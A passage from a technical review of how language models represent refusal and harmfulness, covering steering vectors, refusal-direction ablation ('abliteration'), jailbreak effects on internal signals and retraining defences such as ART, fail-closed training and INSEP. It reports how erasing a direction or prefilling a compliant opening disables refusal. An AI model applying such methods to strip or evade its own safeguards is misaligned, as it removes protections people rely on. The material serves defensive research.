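Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. The results for Qwen2.5 7B suggest that this is not the full explanation. At the highest strength, the repaired vectors lowered attack success by an average of about 10 points when added and 20 when subtracted. Steering along a single refusal direction could not lower attack success in both cases, because reversing the sign would reverse the effect. The optimisation also rewarded refusal beyond the unsteered level, so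 it may have found a new way to make attacks fail as well as removing the old damage.

The limit on false refusals was essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped it for one vector in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 13 points. When they also dropped the requirement to keep the vector's intended effect, refusals rose by 50 points, and attack success was only about 2 points lower than with both constraints.

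The directions they learned for different behaviours were related but not the same, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, so a developer would have to repeat the optimisation for each new vector. Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of including harmful prompts in the data used to build the compliance vector. In early results, safety losses were smaller and the vector remained useful on harmless requests.

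## Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals inside the model

Steering vectors that barely overlap with the refusal direction can still weaken refusal, so it matters what that direction represents. Arditi and colleagues conceded that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Later experiments suggest that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, erasing the refusal direction would leave the model's information about harm in place, and strengthening that direction would not add to it.

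### Two positions in the prompt

Before a chat model processes a request, software wraps it in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words to mark the end of the message and the start of the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activation at the last token of the request with the activation at the last token of the template. Both activations can hold information about the whole request, since no part of it comes after either token.

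When the researchers left out the closing template tokens, three chat models refused fewer harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Harmful requests refused (%) | With closing tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0 | 81.3 |

The closing tokens are the same for every request, so they carry no information about what the user asked. Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal signal may not form until the model reaches these tokens. The drop in refusals without them is weak evidence on its own, because a prompt without its usual ending is also an unfamiliar input.

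Better evidence comes from requests that the model handles wrongly. At each position, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of answered harmless)

where h is the request's activation. A positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful group. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so they cannot show which of the two the score measures. Harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused can.

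At the last token of the request, these mistakes mostly fell on the side that matched the request's harmfulness, but at the last token of the template they fell on the side that matched what the model did. For example, Llama-3 refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. On average, harmless requests like this one looked harmless at the first position and looked like refused requests at the second. A simple detector of violent words would have put them on the harmful side at both positions.

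### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues used difference-in-means to calculate a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. In Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees.

Adding either direction to harmless instructions could make a model refuse. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%, but in the other two models the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals. Refusal counts therefore cannot show whether the two directions do different things.

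The researchers needed a task in which treating a request as harmful and refusing it lead to different words. They took an instruction, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that treats the instruction as harmful therefore has to give a word of acceptance, whereas a push toward refusing should favour "No".

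| Instruction | Steering | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Moves from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Moves from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm both from harmful to harmless and the reverse, and steering along the refusal direction did not. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless instructions also tended to produce "Certainly", which here meant that the instruction was harmful. That would be strange if the direction measured harm, but it makes sense if the direction mainly affects whether the reply opens with words of refusal or acceptance.

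The table's comparison is flawed because the two directions were applied to different tokens. Zhao and colleagues explain in an appendix that they applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when limited to the instruction. The limited test is still informative, since the harmfulness direction did change the answer from those tokens. The researchers also had to reword the question for some models, which otherwise ignored it and answered the original instruction.

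They call their paper an existence proof, and all three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions differed most in the later layers.

### Requests that look harmful and still get an answer

If the two signals are separate, a jailbreak could suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal stays high. Zhao and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks that had succeeded. They averaged the score s over all layers at the last token of the request and counted how often the average was positive.

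| Successful jailbreaks still scored as harmful (%) | Adversarial suffix | Role-play template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 |

Nearly every suffix attack left the request on the harmful side, even though the model answered it. This probably settles the earlier conflict over suffixes between Arditi and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, who may have measured different signals. By contrast, persuasion attacks, which rewrite the request with reasons why answering would be acceptable, often lowered the harmfulness score as well.

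Fine-tuning gave a similar result to the suffixes. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

These scores are less reliable on unfamiliar material. On a set of texts that OpenAI uses to test content filters, the Qwen2 version detected only 21.5% of the sexual content. It detected 94.1% after the researchers added 50 examples of sexual content to the harmful group. The harmfulness signal therefore seems to consist of several signals for different kinds of harm, and a detector built on it, like those used in conditional steering, will miss kinds of harm that its examples don't include.

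### Concept cones

Refusal may not have a single direction either. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, researchers used numerical optimisation to look for sets of directions at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, for which every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N·b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

controls refusal. Adding more of r has to make refusal more likely. Erasing r has to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless ones nearly unchanged. They call such a region a concept cone. The weights cannot be negative because moving against one of the directions would weaken refusal.

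The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and erased them one at a time. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became much less effective, and this happened sooner in smaller models. Five is therefore a rough limit on what the search could find, not a count of refusal directions.

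Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the researchers erased one, the activations in later layers had a smaller component along the other, because those layers compute from the edited activations. The researchers therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. They still found several directions that met this condition and each disabled some refusals, though each new one worked less well than those before it.

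In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of these independent directions together worked better than erasing one, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is the best evidence so far that refusal has more than one mechanism. But the search trained every direction toward the same target replies, which the researchers say may have limited how different the directions could be.

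### How several directions can control one decision

An invented example shows how a cone of directions can exist when refusal depends on one number. Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the later layers produce a refusal when

x₁ + x₂ > 5

A harmful prompt has the activation (4, 3), which sums to 7, and a harmless prompt has (0, 0). The table shows the sums after someone erases a direction from the harmful prompt's activation, or adds 6 units of that direction to the harmless prompt's activation.

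| Direction | Harmful prompt after erasing | Harmless prompt after adding |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 6 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 8.5 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 7 | 0 |

Erasing any of the top three directions turns refusal off, and adding it turns refusal on. The same is true of every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and together these directions form a two-dimensional cone. The bottom direction has no effect because it raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves their sum unchanged. The directions that control refusal all act through this sum, so their number is weak evidence of how many separate decisions the model makes.

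The example also shows why erasing two directions can work better than erasing one. Erasing the first entry stops the refusal for a prompt at (8, 2) but not for one at (2, 8), and erasing the second entry does the reverse. Erasing both entries stops both refusals, even though the entries contribute to the same sum.

The gain in Gemma 2 2B is therefore consistent with the model making a single decision. However, if the model wrote the sum of its inputs back into the residual stream along one direction, erasing that direction alone should have worked as well as erasing all the inputs. Either difference-in-means found that direction imperfectly, or some refusals in Gemma 2 2B do not depend on it.

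### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* builds separate directions for eleven kinds of prompt, including requests for help with crime, hate speech, questions with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

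Adding any of the directions changed refusal rates in much the same way, as expected from the earlier accuracy figures. The main difference was in the wording. For example, the direction from incomplete questions made the model briefly express confusion, while the one from questions about having a body made it stress that it was not human.

Erasing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused.

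| Direction erased (%) | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The mixture is also a single direction, calculated from a pool of all kinds of prompts. So one direction can disable most refusals if it is chosen correctly.

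A simple calculation can account for both results. Suppose that each of the eleven directions combines a shared direction c with a part of its own, in equal amounts:

rᵢ = 0.71·c + 0.71·sᵢ

If the individual parts sᵢ are at right angles to each other and to c, the cosine similarity between any two of the directions is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding any rᵢ pushes the activation along c, and a larger dose makes up for the part that points elsewhere. Erasing has no dose to increase, and erasing a single rᵢ removes only half of an activation's component along c, which is the component that matters if refusal depends on c. Averaging the eleven directions makes their individual parts largely cancel, so erasing the average removes about 92% of the component along c.

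The researchers' analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this. It found a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, and many others that appeared in only one or a few kinds. But the low figures for the safety direction are puzzling, because in the 2024 study, erasing one difference-in-means direction removed nearly all refusal phrases from the same Llama-3 model. The 2026 study itself found that erasing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety prompts, while the model still refused prompts that were incomplete or beyond its abilities about 30% to 50% of the time. Mixing these kinds of prompts in the test pool would lower the overall figure, though probably not to 1.8%.

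### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control a behaviour, rather than how many exist. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number t such that each added direction up to t strengthens control, both when adding the behaviour and when erasing it, and further directions bring little improvement. A reply counts as a success only if it shows the intended change and remains coherent.

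In tests of subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, one dimension was enough in both models for refusals that come from safety training. Three methods of calculating the direction gave different results. All three worked about equally well in Qwen, but only two worked in Llama. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average difference between the two groups before looking for directions, so it may have removed the most useful part.

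Wang and colleagues also told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fusion. Five dimensions were not enough to control these refusals. Erasing those dimensions had little effect in Llama and made many of Qwen's replies incoherent. Directions taken from safety refusals did not help much either.

This does not establish that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions. The researchers found their directions by comparing activations at the end of finished replies, some refusing and some helpful. An activation at that point may reflect the text the model has just written instead of its earlier decision to refuse, so a sixth direction from the same source might not have helped. Each test also used only 50 prompts, on two fairly small models.

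Still, the result fits Llama-2, which gave few harmful replies after ablation as long as its system prompt included an instruction to be careful. But instructions do not always give a model another way to refuse. In Wang and colleagues' two models, erasing one direction stopped refusals of harmful requests even when the prompt included an instruction to decline them.

Refusals caused by a lack of knowledge are closer to safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt the model should refuse because it cannot know the answer, one it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to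 recognise safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Son and colleagues conclude that models first encode that they will refuse and then encode the reason in the last layers, where the two kinds of refusal diverge. The similarities they report are higher than those among the eleven kinds, probably in part because their matched prompts shared a topic and format. They also kept only the sets of prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which left out ambiguous cases.

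### The bottleneck account

These results suggest an explanation for why removing refusal is easier than steering toward safety. Suppose a model has many detectors, each responding to a different kind of harm, and they all feed one refusal signal:

S = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_n·D_n

Here Dᵢ is the output of one detector and wᵢ is how strongly it contributes to S. The model refuses when S passes a threshold. Erasing S disconnects every detector from refusal without damaging any of them, so the model can still describe which requests are harmful. As in the threshold example, adding a constant to S raises it equally for every request, so the constant carries no information about which ones are harmful. A jailbreak can also lower S without changing the detectors' outputs.

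Zhao and colleagues' results support the idea that a model has many detectors for harm but one refusal signal. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. For the refusal directions, the figure was 0.89. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence could change every reply about requests in that category to "No". Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did this for only 32% of the replies, and subtracting the average of all categories did it for 52%. The direction for adult content also reached 100%, so some categories probably share a detector.

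Other experiments have cut the connection between detecting harm and refusing. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the attention heads that carry out refusal and then greatly strengthened the model's harm signal, but the refusals did not return. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. When the researchers added a harm signal in a single pass, it faded before it reached the output.

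In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) erased the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements changed by only 0.02. To study what influences refusal, Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping more of the model's moral representations had a growing effect on its moral judgements, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at the level produced by one harm direction. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representations.

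The token at which the model commits to a reply is also a narrow channel in the literal sense. Reblitz-Richardson measured its participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations really use:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one axis. If the variance is spread evenly over ten axes, the ratio is 10, and if it all lies along one, the ratio is 1. Four models had ratios between 8.6 and 14.7 at this token. At tokens within the request, the ratio was above 33 in the three models for which Reblitz-Richardson gives a comparison. Part of the gap may arise because the template token is identical in every prompt, which leaves less to vary. A channel of about ten dimensions is also wider than the single signal in the bottleneck account.

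The refusal direction in OLMo-3 seems to come mostly from post-training. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the later refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that base models in four other families already separate the two kinds of prompt along the chat model's refusal direction. Both findings can be true, since a weak overlap may be enough to separate groups that are far apart. The bottleneck account does not explain why training would concentrate refusal in this way.

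### What the account leaves unexplained

The bottleneck account covers only refusals that come from safety training, and it is incomplete even for those. It has trouble explaining the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B and some differences between models. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, Llama-3.1 8B drew on broad moral content when refusing, unlike OLMo-3. The written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, could lead it into or out of a refusal, so a signal at the end of the prompt does not settle whether such a model refuses. Newer OLMo models also kept much more of their refusal after direction-based removal, which would not be expected if refusal depended on a single signal.

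A model can also detect a problem without this triggering a refusal. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied questions that have no possible answer. Across 11 models, the direction for recognising such questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction, and the models often answered anyway. This is compatible with the bottleneck account, but that account needs to explain which detectors feed the refusal signal.

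The claim that a constant push carries no information is strictly true only of the signal S, because a real steering vector also changes other things. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, steering with a direction found by optimisation produced more refusals of the harmful prompts in XSTest than steering with the difference-in-means direction, at the same rate of over-refusal. If every direction acted only through S, the choice of direction would not have mattered. The eleven refusal directions showed no such differences, but most of the doses were too strong to reveal any.

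Two kinds of result would refute the bottleneck account. The first would be that, after researchers erased the refusal signal, strengthening the detector for one kind of harm, such as fraud, made the model refuse fraud requests again at close to its normal rate. That detector would then have its own route to refusal. The second would be that erasing one independent direction stopped refusals about fraud but not violence, and erasing another did the reverse, which would also show separate routes. *Knowing without Acting* comes closest to the first test, and its result supports the bottleneck account.

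The account would also be refuted if steering toward safety with a constant push along the refusal signal raised d′, the measure of how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, on new jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that resemble them. The increase would have to hold at several doses, because a good result at one dose can come from shifting the threshold. Shah and colleagues' vector, which stopped many jailbreaks before it caused false refusals, is the nearest candidate. But they built it from the difference between disguised and plain requests, so it may push along something other than the refusal signal. A gain from it would therefore not refute the account by itself.

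## Models retrained to keep refusing after the direction is removed

The bottleneck account does not explain why safety training would concentrate refusal in so few directions. One possible reason is that the refusals in the training data are so alike. If so, the weakness comes from the usual way of teaching refusal, and developers could avoid it by training differently, as several groups have tried to do. Their defences are part of the weights, so someone with the weights cannot simply leave them out, as they could with run-time steering.

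### How repeated openings concentrate training

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute, has published versions from each stage of training. The version before chat training refused little, and erasing a difference-in-means direction had almost no effect on it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, and erasing the direction made it answer some of them. Later versions kept roughly the same direction, but their refusal was easier to disable. The stages differ in data and method, so this comparison does not show what created the direction.

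Labunets traces it to the first token of the refusal. At the last layer, the model scores each possible next token k by comparing the activation with a vector w_k that belongs to that token. If a refusal in the training data begins with token r, a training step pushes the activation roughly along

w_r − Σ p_k·w_k

where p_k is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. The push is toward the vector for the refusal's first word and away from the words that the model was about to write. If every refusal begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry", every harmful prompt gets a push toward the same vector, whatever its subject.

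To measure how concentrated a set of pushes is, Labunets uses the stable rank. Put the pushes for all the prompts into the rows of a matrix M. Then

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁² is the total squared length of the rows along the direction that captures the most of it, σ₂² is the total along the next best direction at right angles, and so on. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line and 10 if they spread evenly over ten directions. Its reciprocal, 1/sr, is the largest share of the total squared length that erasing a single direction can delete.

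The same measure applies to the first words themselves. Give each refusal a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. Labunets proves that the stable rank of this matrix is 1 divided by the share of the commonest first token. For ten refusals, this gives:

| First words of ten refusals | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All "I" | 100% | 1 |
| Eight "I", two others | 80% | 1.25 |
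| Five "I", five others, all different | 50% | 2 |
| Five different words, twice each | 20% | 5 |

Six different openings give a stable rank of only 2 if half the refusals begin with "I", so a developer who wants to spread out the training has to make the openings about equally common as well as varied.

The activations will spread out less than the words do, because the second part of the push, Σ p_k·w_k, is similar for every prompt if the model's current predictions are similar. In OLMo, this limited how far varied openings could raise the stable rank at the last layer.

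Labunets then compared the refusal direction with the activation changes that such training steps cause. Steps toward refusals moved the activations along the direction, and steps toward compliant replies or random English words moved them the opposite way. For 60 prompts, both the training changes and the differences between harmful prompts and the harmless average had stable ranks of about 1 to 3. The main axis of the training changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 in the layer that supplied the direction.

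### Varied openings and resistance to removal

Labunets tested in two ways whether varied openings make refusal harder to remove. One test left the model unchanged and compared sets of 80 harmful prompts, whose refusals in a public dataset began with 1 to 16 different words per set. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing the direction reduced refusal slightly less on them. However, each set contained different prompts, and the model's own refusals varied much less than those in the dataset, so the subjects of the prompts could explain the result.

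The other test is more convincing because it varied only the refusals. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Training stopped when a copy refused at least 60% of the time. Erasing the refusal direction had less effect on the copies trained on more varied openings.

This result comes from only one model, which has 1 billion parameters and had newly learned to refuse chemistry questions. The effect of removal also peaked during a narrow part of training, so the result depends on when training stops. Labunets tested the removal of only one direction and doubts that varied refusals alone would be a complete defence.

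### Safety training that mostly affects the first few words

Qi and colleagues argued that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, as summarised in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025). If so, an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply can get past the point where the model would have refused. People who run a model themselves can do this without editing any weights.

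Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, started models' replies with one fixed, compliant opening. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, this raised attack success from 15% to 30% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, from 16% to 37% in one with 3 billion and from 13% to 20% in one with 8 billion. Erasing a refusal direction raised it to 68%, 59% and 85%, respectively. Even after a compliant opening, the models gave no harmful reply to most requests, so shallow training can explain only part of their refusals. A better-chosen opening might have worked more often.

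Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that the model learns to refuse later in a reply too. Coalson and Hong (2026) tested this on five models against six jailbreak methods in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. Average attack success fell from 28.4% to 11.1%, but the results varied by model. In Gemma-2 9B it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. In Llama-3 8B it fell from 10.9% to 2.2%, but the model also began refusing many harmless requests, answering only 26% of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 98% before the training.

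### Refusals that begin with an explanation

Abu Shairah and colleagues, who also developed ROSI, changed the wording of the refusals. Each refusal in their training data begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request and gives an ethical reason. GPT-4o wrote these extended refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, and the researchers added 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful. They retrained three models and erased a refusal direction from both the original and the retrained versions. The table gives percentages, with refusal measured on 550 harmful questions.

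| | Refused before removal | Refused after removal | MMLU before removal | MMLU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, retrained | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, retrained | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, retrained | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

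Removing the direction lowered refusal by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9 in the retrained ones. The retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removal then lowered them by another 4.6 points in the retrained Llama-2 and 5.2 in the smaller retrained Qwen, much more than in the originals. A developer might welcome this second loss, because it falls on the person who makes the edit.

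Labunets's account would predict this result, because an overview of the topic begins with different words for different requests. But the extended refusals are also longer, give reasons and come from another model, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations. In the smaller Qwen, removing the refusal direction shrank this distance by 38% in the original model and 13% in the retrained one. In Llama-2, it shrank by 26% and 18%. The gap between original and retrained models was smaller in Llama-2, yet refusal survived almost as well in the retrained Llama-2 as in the retrained Qwen. The distance is therefore a poor guide to how much refusal remains.

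The study compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with other defences. Its harmless test material also does not show whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, a problem with most methods that strengthen refusal.

### Training the model while the direction is missing

Another approach keeps ordinary refusals but trains the model under attack. ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, erases the refusal direction from the activations during training on harmful prompts and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It therefore minimises

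−log P(refusal | harmful prompt, with r erased)

so that the model has to learn a way of refusing that does not depend on r. DeepRefusal extends this by erasing the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens and by starting some replies with a harmful opening. Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal but left out ReFAT, because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

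Kuo and colleagues simulate the weight edit instead. Their method is abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. At every training step, it makes an edited copy of the model, choosing the version of the edit that makes harmful replies most likely. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce

−log CE(edited copy, harmful reply)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high for an unlikely reply. A second term keeps the unedited model refusing. The logarithm probably helps to limit the damage. Raising the loss from 1 to 10 improves the objective by 2.3, but raising it from 10 to 20 improves it by only 0.7, so the training gains little by making harmful replies ever more unlikely.

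Kuo and colleagues combined ART with TAR and SEAM, two earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates this fine-tuning during training, and SEAM makes a model's general abilities collapse if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The table shows percentages for Gemma 3 1B. Harmless refusals are refusals of everyday Alpaca instructions.

| Defence | Attack success after removal | Attack success after removal and a compliant opening | Harmless refusals |
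|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 96 | 0 |
| ART | 49 | 67 | 11 |
| SEAM | 80 | 76 | 3 |
| SEAM and ART | 64 | 68 | 9 |
| TAR | 76 | 66 | 13.5 |
| TAR and ART | 55 | 56 | 5 |

ART alone roughly halved attack success but left models refusing one in nine everyday requests. Adding ART to TAR reduced refusals of harmless requests, so these unwanted refusals do not simply add up when defences are combined. In Llama-3.1 8B, ART cut attack success from 99% to 65%.

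These figures probably overstate how well any single edited model would work. Kuo and colleagues edited each model in many different ways and counted a request as answered if at least one of the edited copies answered it. They used the same rule for every row, though, so the comparison between defences still holds.

### Training in several independent directions

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it denies access when part of it breaks, like an electric lock that stays locked in a power cut. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in ordinary chat models does the opposite, because the loss of one direction leaves the model answering harmful requests. Their training builds up backups in rounds. In each round, they use numerical optimisation to find a direction that disables refusal in the current model. They then erase it, together with every direction from earlier rounds, while they train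 the model to refuse harmful prompts:

x′ = x − Q·Qᵀx

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. When Q has one column, erasing its span is ordinary directional ablation. After ten rounds, the model has been trained to refuse with ten directions erased. On harmless prompts, the researchers erase nothing and penalise any change from the original model's next-token probabilities.

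In Llama-3 8B, erasing all ten directions from the finished model raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. The researchers also trained a version in which each round erased only the newest direction. That model learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but erasing them all raised attack success to 97%. The model therefore has to learn each direction while the others are erased, or erasing them all can still stop it from refusing.

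The ten-direction test erased the same directions as the training, so by itself it is weak evidence about what happens when someone erases a new direction calculated from the finished model. The last five directions were also almost inactive, even on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that do not correspond to a single direction.

The first five directions help explain why the method also works against jailbreaks, since each attack left some of the refusal signal in place. GCG weakened all five by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by more than half but the next three by 25% to 45%. The table shows percentages before and after the training.

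| Model | Average attack success, six jailbreaks | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Average score on six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | 72 → 46 | 58.5 → 57.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 98 → 92 | 61.2 → 61.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 98 → 88 | 61.2 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 100 → 76 | 67.5 → 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | 94 → 96 | 68.4 → 68.0 |

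Capability barely changed, but over-refusal rose sharply in two of the five models. The XSTest over-refusal figures come from only 50 prompts, so each prompt changes the rate by 2 percentage points. The researchers ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR directly against each retrained model, which is a harder test than the fixed jailbreak collections used to test ROSI.

The attack success rate for the fail-closed models fell to 1.6%, averaged over all models and attacks. The best competing defence, latent adversarial training (LAT), had a rate of 2.1%, and chance could explain the difference. LAT perturbs a model's activations during training to provoke harmful replies and teaches the model to resist. Models trained with LAT answered fewer harmless prompts on average than the fail-closed models did.

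Retraining Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5 14B stopped nearly all jailbreaks, and the models still answered most harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Steering by a constant amount along the refusal direction has rarely achieved both. Retraining can change how a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, which constant steering cannot do.

### Hiding the difference along the direction

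Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, target the calculation that removal depends on. Difference-in-means finds a useful direction because harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart along it. Their training makes the two groups overlap there. They measure separation along the direction as

d = (average of harmful − average of harmless)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

In the earlier threshold example, plainly harmful prompts averaged 8 and harmless ones averaged 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, so d is 36/2 = 18. Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change d, so the model cannot lower d just by shrinking its activations.

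A model can lose this separation and still be able to distinguish the groups. Here is an invented example with two harmful and two harmless prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 3) | (−1, −2.6) | (0, 0.2) |
| Harmless | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

The averages differ only in the second entry, so difference-in-means picks out that entry. Its d is 0.04/16.84, or about 0.002, and the groups overlap almost completely. Erasing it leaves the harmful prompts with first entries of 1 and −1 and the harmless ones with 0. Later layers can still tell them apart by the absolute value of the first entry, so the model can go on refusing.

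At each training step, Brugere and colleagues select the prompts that are currently easiest to separate and adjust the model to reduce d on them. Three other loss terms preserve the original model's refusals, preserve its ordinary answers, and train the retrained model to refuse after a compliant opening.

The terms that preserve behaviour are essential. When the researchers dropped the term for ordinary answers, Qwen2.5 7B gave almost no harmful help, but only 58% of its replies addressed the question. When they dropped only the term for d, the harm score after ordinary removal rose from 0.05 to 0.38. This score is a classifier's grade from 0 to 1 for how much the replies help with harmful requests.

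In Llama-3.2 1B, the researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. It fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, about what guessing would give. Another direction still separated the groups 99.9% of the time, so the information remained in the model. Erasing this other direction did not help an attacker either. The harm score was 0.036, compared with 0.395 when the researchers did the same to the undefended model. Because this direction already separates the groups at the model's first layer, before any processing that could lead to a refusal, they conclude that it reflects the content of the prompts and has little to do with the decision to refuse.

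### Seven defences on eight models

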